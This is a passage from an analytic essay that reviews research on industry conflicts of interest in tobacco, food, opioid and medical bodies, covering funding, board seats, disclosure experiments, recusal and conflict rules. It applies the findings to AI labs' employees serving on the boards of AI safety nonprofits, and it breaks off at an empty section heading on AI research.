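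Formal independence can also confuse people about what they have to disclose. In 2020 a doctor published an article on smoking during the pandemic and declared that neither he nor the research centre he directed had received tobacco industry funding. The journal's *Correction* (2021) stated that the centre had received grants from the foundation. He may have believed his declaration, since the foundation described itself as independent, but readers would still have wanted to know where the money originally came from.

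The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says it no longer takes tobacco industry money.

### The International Life Sciences Institute

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) is a nonprofit that works on nutrition and food safety. Food and drink companies pay for membership, and company employees serve beside academics on its boards, much as they do at the Partnership on AI. *The architecture of the state was transformed in favour of the interests*, a study of the food industry in Colombia, lists two professors (one retired) and employees of Nestlé and the dairy company Alpina among the local branch's board members. Coca-Cola, Kellogg, PepsiCo and Unilever were also members of the branch in 2019.

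ILSI has said in its defence that it does not lobby and that at least half of its trustees come from universities and public bodies. GovAI planned a similar limit on industry directors. Such a limit protects independence less than it appears to if the academics also depend on the companies, or if the company members bring most of the proposals.

*Pushing partnerships* (Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler, 2020) tested ILSI's claim to independence using 15,078 pages of correspondence that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, had obtained through records requests to four American universities. It concluded that companies used ILSI to influence research and policy. Ruskin works for the campaign group, which also chose where to send the requests, so the correspondence may show ILSI at its worst.

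*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* summarises the work of other researchers who reached similar conclusions. Mialon and colleagues found that ILSI had promoted principles of scientific integrity that ignored the risks of taking corporate money. If so, an industry-funded body was helping to write the standards for industry-funded research. Greenhalgh studied ILSI's work on obesity and found that some scientists cooperated because they already shared its views, while others took industry money that they did not always declare. Some scientists and officials may not have realised how far the companies controlled the agenda.

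Mars, a member company that came to share part of the criticism, left ILSI in 2018 and said it did not want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies". Membership fees alone prove little, however. *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?* reproduces a list of organisations to which Coca-Cola made membership payments. The list includes both ILSI and the National Academies, whose standards on conflicts of interest are among the strictest in medicine.

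### The American Pain Foundation and opioid makers

The American Pain Foundation described itself as a voice for patients in pain. In December 2011 the news organisation ProPublica reported that drug and device companies had supplied about 90% of its $5 million income the year before. Doctors governed the foundation, and several had taken speaking or consulting fees from companies that made opioid painkillers. Its guides for patients and journalists played down the risk of addiction. The foundation said its funders did not influence its positions. It closed in May 2012, blaming its finances, as a US Senate committee began to investigate links between opioid makers and pain groups.

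Its directors' sincerity is hard to judge. Many doctors in the 1990s believed that medicine neglected pain, and some of them would have campaigned for wider use of opioids without payment. As with the Harvard nutrition scientists, the companies may have found people who already agreed with them and helped them reach a larger audience.

Opioid makers also built groups of their own. In July 2011 Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, launched the Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition to "align and address issues in pain management", with emphasis on the abuse of drugs. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* reports that, of the first 19 members listed in a directory in the company's files, nine were Janssen employees and four came from universities or academic medical centres. An internal document gave the purpose as "influencing the pain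 narrative". Janssen's employees were just short of a majority, but there were so many of them that an outsider could hardly have missed that the coalition was Janssen's.

Mallinckrodt, another opioid maker, had outsiders present its Alliance for Balanced Pain Management. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* describes the alliance's first summit in November 2014. An American Cancer Society employee on the steering committee introduced the group's aims, and a doctor from a leading cancer centre spoke about its possible role. A Senate report later noted that the doctor had received substantial funding from opioid makers. Their remarks fitted Mallinckrodt's plans to promote its wider range of products. The cancer society employee may have joined for good reasons of her own, but her presence made the alliance look less like a company project.

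### How common the ties are

*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) used tax returns, annual reports and websites to count industry people on the boards of 104 American patient groups. These were ordinary, mostly respected charities with at least $7.5 million in yearly revenue. Thirty-seven (36%) had a current executive of a drug, device or biotechnology company on the board, and four others had a former one. In 12 groups, a current executive held a leading position such as chair.

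The true share is probably higher, because 27 of the groups did not say where their board members worked. Among the 77 that did, nearly half had a current industry executive on their boards. McCoy and colleagues found that at least 83% of the groups took industry money, but only 12% published a policy on conflicts of interest arising from their own ties to companies.

ClearHealthCosts (2023) reported a more recent count by Yale researchers, in which 37 of the 50 patient groups with the highest revenue (74%) had board members with industry ties, and 11 had a chief executive or executive director with such ties. The 74% is not directly comparable with McCoy's 36%, because the Yale team counted past as well as current ties and looked only at the richest groups. BioSpace's *Industry Ties to Patient Advocacy Board Members, Execs Raise Concerns* presents the two figures together, which could mislead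 readers into thinking that the share had doubled.

*Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry* (Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues, 2020) examined payments to doctors who run professional associations, which train other doctors and write treatment guidelines. Of 328 leaders of ten associations, 235 (72%) had received payments from drug or device companies in the years around their time in office, totaling almost $130 million.

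Most of that money, about $105 million, was for research, and the companies paid it mainly to the universities and hospitals where the leaders ran the studies rather than to the leaders themselves. Consulting fees, royalties, meals and similar payments came to about $25 million. The median leader of the American Society of Clinical Oncology was linked to $518,000 in payments, compared with $212 at the American Psychiatric Association. An association of cancer doctors might struggle to find experienced leaders who had never run a company trial, but the psychiatrists evidently found leaders with very little industry money. That weakens the claim that expertise and company payments always come together. Moynihan and colleagues thought their figures strengthened the case for reform.

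Recorded industry ties are less common among medical leaders in Australia than in the United States. Karanges, Ting and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments to leaders*, found payments to 48 of 197 leaders (24%) of associations concerned with diabetes and heart disease or with general medicine. They used the industry's own transparency reports over two and a half years, whereas the American figures came from a government database and covered up to six years for each leader, so differences in the records may explain part of the gap.

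None of these surveys tested whether the ties changed what the organisations did, but one asked patient groups' leaders about pressure from donors. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) reported that 22 of the 289 who replied (8%) said they felt pressure to conform to the interests of corporate donors. Most of these groups were small, and two thirds took industry money. The 8% figure is reassuring only if people notice influence and admit to it. Someone funded by a company for views they already hold would feel no pressure.

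### How advisers with company ties voted

Votes are easier to study than influence over a charity's strategy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. The experts vote in public and must report their financial interests, so researchers can compare how experts with and without financial ties voted on the same question.

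Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the industry ties and votes of 1,379 committee members, who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the drug's maker, known as its sponsor, were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with no ties. The difference was largest for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone.

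The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into the probability that a member with ties would side with the sponsor, assuming a member without ties would have an even chance of doing so.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value | Chance of such a vote, if 50% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only, any kind of tie | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
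| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has described the results similarly. According to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, she told a conference that a tie to the sponsor might raise the chance of a favourable vote by ten percentage points. She said the chance rose from 50% to 85% for people who advised the sponsor or owned part of it. She called that a very strong effect, but said a financial tie in itself was nothing to be outraged about.

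The estimate for advisory boards is large but imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.6 to 15, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Companies usually pay their advisers, so the estimate combines any effect of the role with any effect of the fee. A company may also invite experts who already think well of its drug.

Earlier studies had found less evidence of a link between FDA advisory committee members' financial ties and their votes. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) notes that two of them, one commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link. Pham-Kanter analyzed far more votes. In testimony to the FDA from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2024), an author of a 2006 study of the same committees recalled finding a "small" relationship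 for certain kinds of tie.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) provides the strongest contrary evidence. Committee members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. The experts' characteristics, such as how much they knew about the subject, explained their votes better than money did. After Congress passed a law that in effect kept people with conflicts off the committees, the members' average expertise fell sharply and the committees voted for approval more often, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have expected.

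That result supports the case for putting industry experts on boards, because it shows a real downside to excluding them. It doesn't show that their industry ties were harmless. Members with less expertise may find it harder to spot weaknesses in a company's evidence, in which case losing the expertise did more harm than reducing the bias did good.

Pham-Kanter's distinction between ties to one company and ties to several would matter a great deal to nonprofits if it were real, but the evidence for it is weak. There is a plausible reason for a difference, since somebody who consults for three rival firms loses little by disappointing one of them, and a vote for one firm's drug may hurt the other two. But Pham-Kanter compared each group with people who had no ties, not with each other, and the odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 are not far apart. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests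 that a gap this large would appear about one time in three even if the two kinds of tie had the same effect. People with many ties may also be the most sought-after experts, who would vote differently anyway.

Ties to competing companies would not cancel out where the companies want the same thing, even if they cancel out in a vote on one drug. Competing cigarette makers backed the Council for Tobacco Research, and they agreed that smokers should not worry about cancer. A safety nonprofit with directors from several labs might therefore rank the labs fairly but still be lenient toward all of them when it discusses a law that would bind them.

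The FDA's committees include representatives of patients and consumers, some of whom come from patient groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a representative who was active in a group with drug company funding. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. Many of these representatives were founders, executive directors or board members of their groups. The public was often not told about these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes, but they point out that at least 60% of votes are not unanimous, so one or two people can sometimes decide the result.

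### What nonprofits told regulators after a gift

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to measuring how company ties change what nonprofits say. US federal agencies must publish most new rules in draft and consider public comments before finalizing them. The researchers collected the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016, and matched them to grants from large US companies' foundations, using the foundations' tax returns.

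They first found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company after receiving its money. For a given company and nonprofit, a grant in the same year or the year before was associated with a 76% increase in the chance that both commented on the same rule, from a base of only 0.175% a year. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made after the comments did not predict them, which is what one would expect if the money came first and the comment followed.

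They then compared the words in the comments. After a grant, a nonprofit's comments were closer to the company's than they usually were, by about 6% of a standard deviation. The shift is small and the evidence for it is weaker (p-value between 0.05 and 0.1). Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative each comment was, to check whether the two sides were using the same words to disagree. They found no sign that the grants made the nonprofits' tone more or less like the company's. The grants' effect on whether nonprofits commented therefore seems clearer than their effect on what the nonprofits said.

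Bertrand and colleagues also looked at what the regulators wrote. An agency has to discuss the comments it received when it publishes a final rule. If a nonprofit that had recently received a company's money also commented, the agency's discussion was about 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. At agencies that usually name commenters, the company's name came up about a third more often. These results held after the researchers accounted for how much the company had spent on lobbying the agency. An official might reasonably give a bank's argument more weight when a charity for poor borrowers makes it too, but would probably give it less after learning that the bank had just given the charity money.

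Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, nonprofits sell their comments. They cite a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists, which had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay and afterwards called the evidence "unclear". The second is industrial selection applied to nonprofits instead of scientists. Companies give money to nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. The nonprofits don't change their positions, but officials still hear more from one side and don't know why.

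The second explanation does not easily account for the timing. A company would have to find a nonprofit that happened to agree with it on a particular rule just before the comments were due. This is possible, since large companies employ people to watch for new rules, but Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies often do it. The small change in wording does not show which explanation is right.

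Some nonprofits resist pressure from corporate donors. Several energy companies gave money to local branches of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and then asked them to support rules that favoured fossil fuels. The national office published a paper denouncing the practice.

### What a seat adds to money

A company can influence a body without a seat on it. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* uses documents from lawsuits to show how Philip Morris approached an Institute of Medicine committee that was writing a report on less harmful tobacco products for the FDA. The company pointed out that expert committees in Canada had included industry scientists. The committee wanted to hear from every side, so it invited Philip Morris and other tobacco companies to contribute. They prepared their messages with lawyers and consultants. The companies were pleased with the report, but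 that does not prove that they changed it.

The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, went further and gave tobacco company representatives places on the group that planned its work on a less hazardous cigarette. The companies knew more about cigarettes than the institute's own scientists did, and they would have to make the new product, so the institute hoped that a friendly approach would win their cooperation. It assumed that they wanted safer cigarettes. Supporters of board ties now give the same two reasons, expertise and cooperation, for having lab staff on nonprofits' boards. Their argument also depends on what the company wants, because expertise helps only if the person who has it is willing to use it for the nonprofit's purpose.

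A board seat adds most to a funder's influence on matters that the grant agreement doesn't cover. A funder can write its goals into the agreement, as Philip Morris International did with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but it can't anticipate everything that will come up, and a director can respond to new issues at once.

The studies barely measure the effect of having industry people on the boards of research and advocacy bodies. Pham-Kanter's advisers sat on companies' advisory boards, which is the reverse of a company employee sitting on a charity's board. *Hall of Mirrors* covers grants from company foundations but not executives' gifts or their seats on boards. McCoy and colleagues knew of no earlier research on conflicts of interest that arise from industry executives sitting on patient groups' boards, and they counted those executives without testing their effect.

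Patient groups would be a good place to test whether industry directors have an effect beyond that of industry money, because some groups take company money but refuse company directors. According to The Rheumatologist, the president of the Arthritis Foundation said that corporate partners did not shape its agenda and that it would not allow industry members on its governing board. In McCoy's sample, at least 49 groups took industry money and reported no current industry executive on the board, although some did not say where their directors worked. Critics have complained that patient groups with industry funding stay silent about drug prices. Researchers could check whether groups with both the money and an executive on the board were quieter about prices than groups with only the money.

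Researchers could also extend the work of Bertrand and colleagues by using charities' tax returns to find out roughly when a company's executive joined each board, then comparing what the charity told regulators before and after. If its comments moved towards the company's only when the charity also received a grant, the seat would matter less than its opponents think. A move without a grant would be the first direct evidence that a seat has an effect of its own.

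## Whether disclosure and recusal correct the bias

A nonprofit that wants a lab employee on its board has to set its conflict rules before such studies are done. Most conflict rules rely on disclosure, because people who know about a tie can in theory allow for it. They add recusal for decisions in which the conflict is strongest. Researchers have tested the theory behind disclosure in experiments, and the early results went against it.

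### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), divided 147 Carnegie Mellon University students into estimators and advisers. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. An estimator read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

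Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes how participants were paid. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they earned the most when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. About half of these advisers' reports carried a note in large bold type disclosing this arrangement to the estimator.

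Advisers also gave Cain and colleagues their own best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised. The table shows the averages. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own best guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
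| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 higher than they believed, while those whose conflict was disclosed to the estimator exaggerated by $7.10. Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the estimator to discount their advice, and they may also feel morally licensed to mislead because the estimator has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined each mechanism and concluded that both can make advice more biased.

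The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, while the gap between suggestions and guesses grew by only about $2.50. Estimators therefore made larger errors and earned less, and the people with the conflict earned more. The differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p-values of 0.052 and 0.07), but the difference in errors easily met it.

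The experiment has a weakness, visible in the table. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice often pulled guesses towards the truth, and an estimator who sensibly distrusted the adviser could end up with a worse answer for that reason alone. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents below the average value of the jars, although individual guesses were further out.

A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged fairly well. It had 261 participants. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average price of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which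 made their estimates more accurate. But disclosure still affected earnings in much the same way as in the coin experiment, because the advice was so much worse with disclosure.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the false figure.

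### When disclosure helps

Unlike a board member from a lab, these student advisers never knew whom they were advising and had no professional duty to be accurate. They also could not turn down the conflict of interest, a difference that matters a great deal.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) first replicated, with a new task, the finding that disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advisees, who could see only a corner of the grid, guessed the number. Advisers earned most if the guess was at least 100 too high. On average, their advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it.

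Sah and Loewenstein then let new advisers choose between earning $5 if the advisee was accurate and $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would learn of their choice, 63% took the option that created a conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% with it. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, with 23% accepting the conflict, probably because advisees learned when an adviser had declined to disclose.

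Disclosure can therefore reduce conflicts that people are able to drop. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan within days of the press coverage, which fits this pattern. A former lab researcher who joins a charity's board might likewise sell their shares rather than list them on the charity's website. A lab's current head of research can end the conflict only by leaving the lab or the board. This case is closer to the first experiment than the second, unless the prospect of publicity stops the nonprofit from offering the seat.

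The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought clients should come first, and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. Charity directors have a legal duty of loyalty to the charity, so disclosure might reduce bias on a board that takes the duty seriously. The adviser's reputation is a less certain safeguard. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy), which reports another coin jar experiment, found that advisers' concern for their reputations restrained self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure.

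Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply outside experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor with a consulting contract usually believes in the treatment, so the patient has no lie to detect. There is also no lie to detect when an AI lab employee honestly thinks a proposed study of the lab is a waste of money.

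Disclosing a conflict to fellow board members can also make it harder for them to disagree. Across six experiments, *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain and felt obliged to help. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. If a director says, "I work for the lab, but I think this project is weak," anyone who then argues for the project may seem to be calling a colleague dishonest. Most of these experiments involved one adviser and one advisee, and a board of five might resist the pressure better, since one sceptic can make it easier for others to disagree.

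Disclosure can also reduce trust in advisers who give good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) call this loss of trust a "disclosure penalty" in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, which reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which the advice was sound. A nonprofit might therefore harm its reputation to gain a lab expert's knowledge and then find that nobody wants to use that knowledge.

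### How doctors read funding statements

Readers of a published report do not have to face its writers, so politeness should not distort their judgement, but they still have to decide how much to discount what they read. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors do this well.

Researchers approached 503 doctors and showed those who took part summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. The trials varied in rigor, and some funding statements named a drug company while others named the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to NEJM Clinician, doctors had more confidence in the rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But they also trusted any trial less if it had company funding, and they had the most confidence in trials that named the NIH.

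Kesselheim and colleagues found that doctors trusted trials less when a company funded them, regardless of the trials' quality. This distrust may be partly reasonable, because sponsored trials in the Cochrane review looked as sound as others on standard measures, so a doctor cannot remove the sponsorship effect by checking the methods. But if doctors distrust good and bad company trials equally, companies have less reason to run good ones. Kesselheim told American Medical News (2012) that disclosure was not a perfect solution.

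Other doctors hardly reacted to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial with Dutch psychiatrists, found no effect of a funding statement on how credible or relevant they considered a trial of an imaginary antipsychotic, although they expressed suspicion of the industry in general. They judged the trial more harshly when its result was positive. Those who met drug company representatives or took company money found it more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no large effect from disclosing funding or conflicts of interest in a summary.

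These studies disagree about whether doctors react to disclosure at all, and doctors know far more about drug companies than most people know about AI labs. A reader who learns that a lab's head of policy sits on a nonprofit's board has no good way to decide how much to discount the nonprofit's next report. A board tie is also most likely to affect which reports the nonprofit writes, and disclosure doesn't help readers correct for the ones it never writes.

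### What existing rules would reveal

Disclosure can be useful even if most readers ignore it, because an institution, a rival or a journalist can act on the information. How useful it is depends on who has to disclose what.

The US Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, requires researchers it funds to tell their university or institute about pay from and shares in a listed company if together they exceed $5,000 (42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F). The total includes pay from the previous 12 months and the interests of a spouse or dependent children. For a private company, researchers must report shares of any value. A researcher with $4,000 of shares in a private lab and no pay from it would therefore no longer have to report them if the lab listed on a stock exchange.

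The institution then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it must have a plan to manage the conflict before it spends any of the grant. The plan can require public disclosure, an independent monitor, a change in the research, the removal of the researcher or the sale of the shares. Anyone can look up a senior researcher's conflict on a website or get the details within five business days of a written request. The details include the company's name and the approximate value of the interest. If the institution missed a conflict or failed to manage it in time, it has 120 days to investigate whether the research was biased and must report any bias it finds.

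The Public Health Service's conflict-of-interest rules go well beyond disclosure, and a safety nonprofit could copy most of them. But they cover only people who take part in the funded research, so a lab employee who sits on the board and votes on the budget without working on any study would not have to report anything. The rules also would not apply to the nonprofit unless it took Public Health Service money.

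Open Payments instead requires the companies to report. Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, makers of drugs and medical devices tell the US government what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes it. The Hospitalist reported that companies paid doctors $12.1 billion between 2013 and 2022. Almost two thirds of eligible doctors, 826,313 people, received something, though the median was $48. Publicity did not end the payments, but it is impossible to tell from the totals whether companies would have paid more without it.

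The database has been more useful for checking what researchers disclose about themselves. Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* describes an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports that two leading journals published in 2017. The analysis matched 118 authors to $7.48 million in payments and found that 81% had failed to disclose payments from industry. Both journals already required disclosure, so the requirement alone had not worked. Outsiders could discover this only because the companies had filed their own records.

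Aaron Mitchell, a cancer specialist in New York, suggested in MDedge's *Greater Transparency of Oncologists' Pharma Relationships Needed* (2024) that publishing industry payments may even have had a perverse effect on doctors. He had earlier found that oncologists who took industry money seemed more likely to prescribe low-value drugs in some situations. His suggestion is a guess about why payments persist, and the simpler explanation that companies find them profitable would explain them equally well.

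An AI equivalent of the Sunshine Act would let outsiders check a nonprofit's statements against the labs' records, but its value would depend on which recipients of payments it covered. In 2009, the Institute of Medicine committee asked Congress for a law that included payments to patient groups and professional societies, which are the closest medical counterparts to safety nonprofits. The Sunshine Act left those groups out.

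Charity law reveals least about a lab employee on a board, since neither Form 990 nor the English register has to show who employs a charity's directors. California, like Maine, allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", but an AI company's employee who serves unpaid is not one, however large their salary and shareholding at the company. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5227* defines interested persons as anyone the charity itself has paid for services within the past 12 months, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director, and a long list of that person's relatives. Every member of a California charity's board could therefore work for the same lab without breaching the limit.

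California also has a rule against self-dealing, which covers a charity's transactions with its directors or with businesses in which they have a financial interest. FindHOALaw lists exceptions to the rule, including some small transactions that the director did not know about. Directors can sue each other over such deals, as Guerrero (2023) explains in *Turner v. Victoria*, an opinion for the state's Supreme Court. If a charity bought computing from a lab in which a director owned a large stake, another director might have grounds to sue. The rule would not apply if the charity decided to stop studying that lab, because that decision involves no transaction.

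### Recusal on a board of five

Recusal takes the person with the conflict out of the room, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to discount their advice. An invented example illustrates the scope of recusal. A nonprofit has five directors, one of whom works for a lab called Northgate, and the board makes four important decisions over a year.

| Decision | Under an ordinary recusal rule |
|---|---|
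| Whether to accept a $400,000 grant from Northgate | The Northgate employee leaves |
| Whether to publish a ranking of labs' safety practices | The Northgate employee leaves |
| Whether to spend next year on criminal misuse of AI or on how labs train their models | The Northgate employee votes |
| Whom to appoint as executive director | The Northgate employee votes |

The grant and the ranking each involve Northgate by name, so the conflict is obvious. An ordinary recusal rule still lets the Northgate employee help set the research agenda and choose the executive director, because the agenda affects all labs and no candidate works for Northgate. Yet those two decisions probably matter more to the lab. If the nonprofit spends the year on criminal misuse, it may have no staff to prepare the next ranking, and the recusal rule would never be applied to it.

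Suppose the other four directors are each equally likely to prefer either agenda and vote independently. They tie in six of the 16 ways they can vote, so the Northgate employee decides the result 37.5% of the time. The lab's preferred agenda would have a 50% chance of winning if the employee had no leaning, and a 69% chance if the employee always voted for it.

Real influence would probably fall in between. If the director with ties to the lab voted for its preferred agenda 60% or 83% of the time, the rates that Pham-Kanter's estimates imply for FDA advisers with ties to a drug's maker, that agenda would win 54% or 62% of the time. This would be hard to notice in a single decision but could change a nonprofit's work over ten years. The effect would be smaller on a board with firm views, because the other directors would tie only 15% of the time if each had an 80% chance of preferring the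 same agenda.

The arithmetic doesn't account for a director who knows more about AI than the others and may persuade them to change their votes. The result also changes substantially if a second lab employee joins the board. Two of CAIF's five trustees work for Google DeepMind. Nothing in CAIF's record suggests that they always vote for the company's preferred option, but if two directors on such a board did, the company would lose only when all three of the others opposed it, or one time in eight.

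The nonprofit could extend recusal to the agenda and the choice of executive director. The lab employee would then have little left to vote on, and the four remaining directors would need a way to break ties. As a compromise, the employee could answer questions about what labs are working on and leave before the discussion, though the coin jar experiments suggest the answers would still influence the other directors. GovAI's rule for strong conflicts, which requires silence as well as recusal, would not allow the employee to answer questions at all.

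### Rules that keep industry out of the leadership

Medicine has considered stricter remedies for the same problem. In *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), which contains the definition of a conflict of interest that the National Academies use, the Institute of Medicine called disclosure "a critical but limited first step". It reasoned that patients and students often don't know enough to judge a disclosed tie, and may have no good alternative if it worries them. Readers of the only outside report on an unreleased AI model are in the same position.

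The committee's advice on clinical guidelines fits a safety nonprofit's board best. Guidelines tell doctors how to treat a disease, so a few panel members can affect the sales of many drugs. The committee wanted panels to take no direct industry funding and generally to exclude people with conflicts of interest. A panel that could not find the expertise elsewhere could include a small minority of people with conflicts, but they could not vote on subjects in which they had a financial interest, and the chair had to be free of conflicts. The committee also wanted panels to ask the public for help finding experts without ties, and to publish their efforts to find them.

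That last requirement would be easy for safety nonprofits to adopt, since one that says it needs a lab employee's knowledge could show whom else it had approached. The ban on voting would be harder to adopt, because almost everything a safety nonprofit studies affects the labs financially.

The committee wanted boards of trustees at institutions such as universities to set up their own committees to judge ties with industry, including those of senior officials. It reasoned that trustees are further from daily pressures than managers are. This works only if the trustees have no such ties themselves. If a lab employee sits on the board, the other directors would have to judge a colleague or bring in someone from outside.

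Rothman and colleagues went further in a proposal for professional medical associations published the same year. According to the summary in Psychiatric News, *Proposals to Reduce Industry Dependence*, presidents and officers should have no financial conflicts while in office, with a threshold of $0. Associations should ask other board members to cut all financial ties to industry while they serve.

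If AI safety nonprofits required board members to give up their financial ties to AI labs, current lab employees could not serve, because they could not give up their salaries and keep their jobs. Former employees could serve if they had sold their shares. Under such a rule, Paul Christiano could have served on Redwood's board if he had no OpenAI shares at the time, but Dario Amodei could not have served on CAIF's. The Partnership on AI could not exist in its present form. The rule would still leave some ties in place, because a former employee may have friends at the lab or hope to return.

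The main drawback of excluding people with industry ties is lost expertise. In the clearest test of an exclusion rule, at the FDA, committees became less expert and more likely to vote for approval. Similarly, safety nonprofit directors who had never worked near a frontier model could accept a lab's assurances too easily. Critics also told the Institute of Medicine committee that strict rules interfere with useful collaboration and treat honest people as suspects.

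Evidence of the benefits is limited. Some medical schools and associations had already tightened their rules by 2009, but the committee found few data on the consequences, good or bad, and had to rely partly on its own judgement. It asked for more research on whether conflict-of-interest policies work.

Most of the leaders whom Moynihan and colleagues examined had received industry payments, so many associations evidently did not follow Rothman's proposal. Leaders of the American Psychiatric Association received very small sums, which suggests that an association can fill its top posts with people who come close to the $0 standard, but nobody has shown that its guidelines are better as a result.

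A safety nonprofit could keep much of the expertise by making a lab employee an adviser instead of a director, as GovAI does with Allan Dafoe. Advisers with conflicts can still sway the people they advise, and disclosure may not help much. But an adviser has no vote on the research agenda or the next executive director, and the board can stop asking for the advice without removing a fellow director.

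## What the evidence from AI shows and how far the comparisons carry over

Nearly all measurements of how industry ties affect research come from medicine, food and tobacco. Three recent papers on AI research show how common some ties are and which subjects company researchers choose. None tests whether ties to companies change researchers' conclusions, and none covers board seats.

### Ties and topics in AI research

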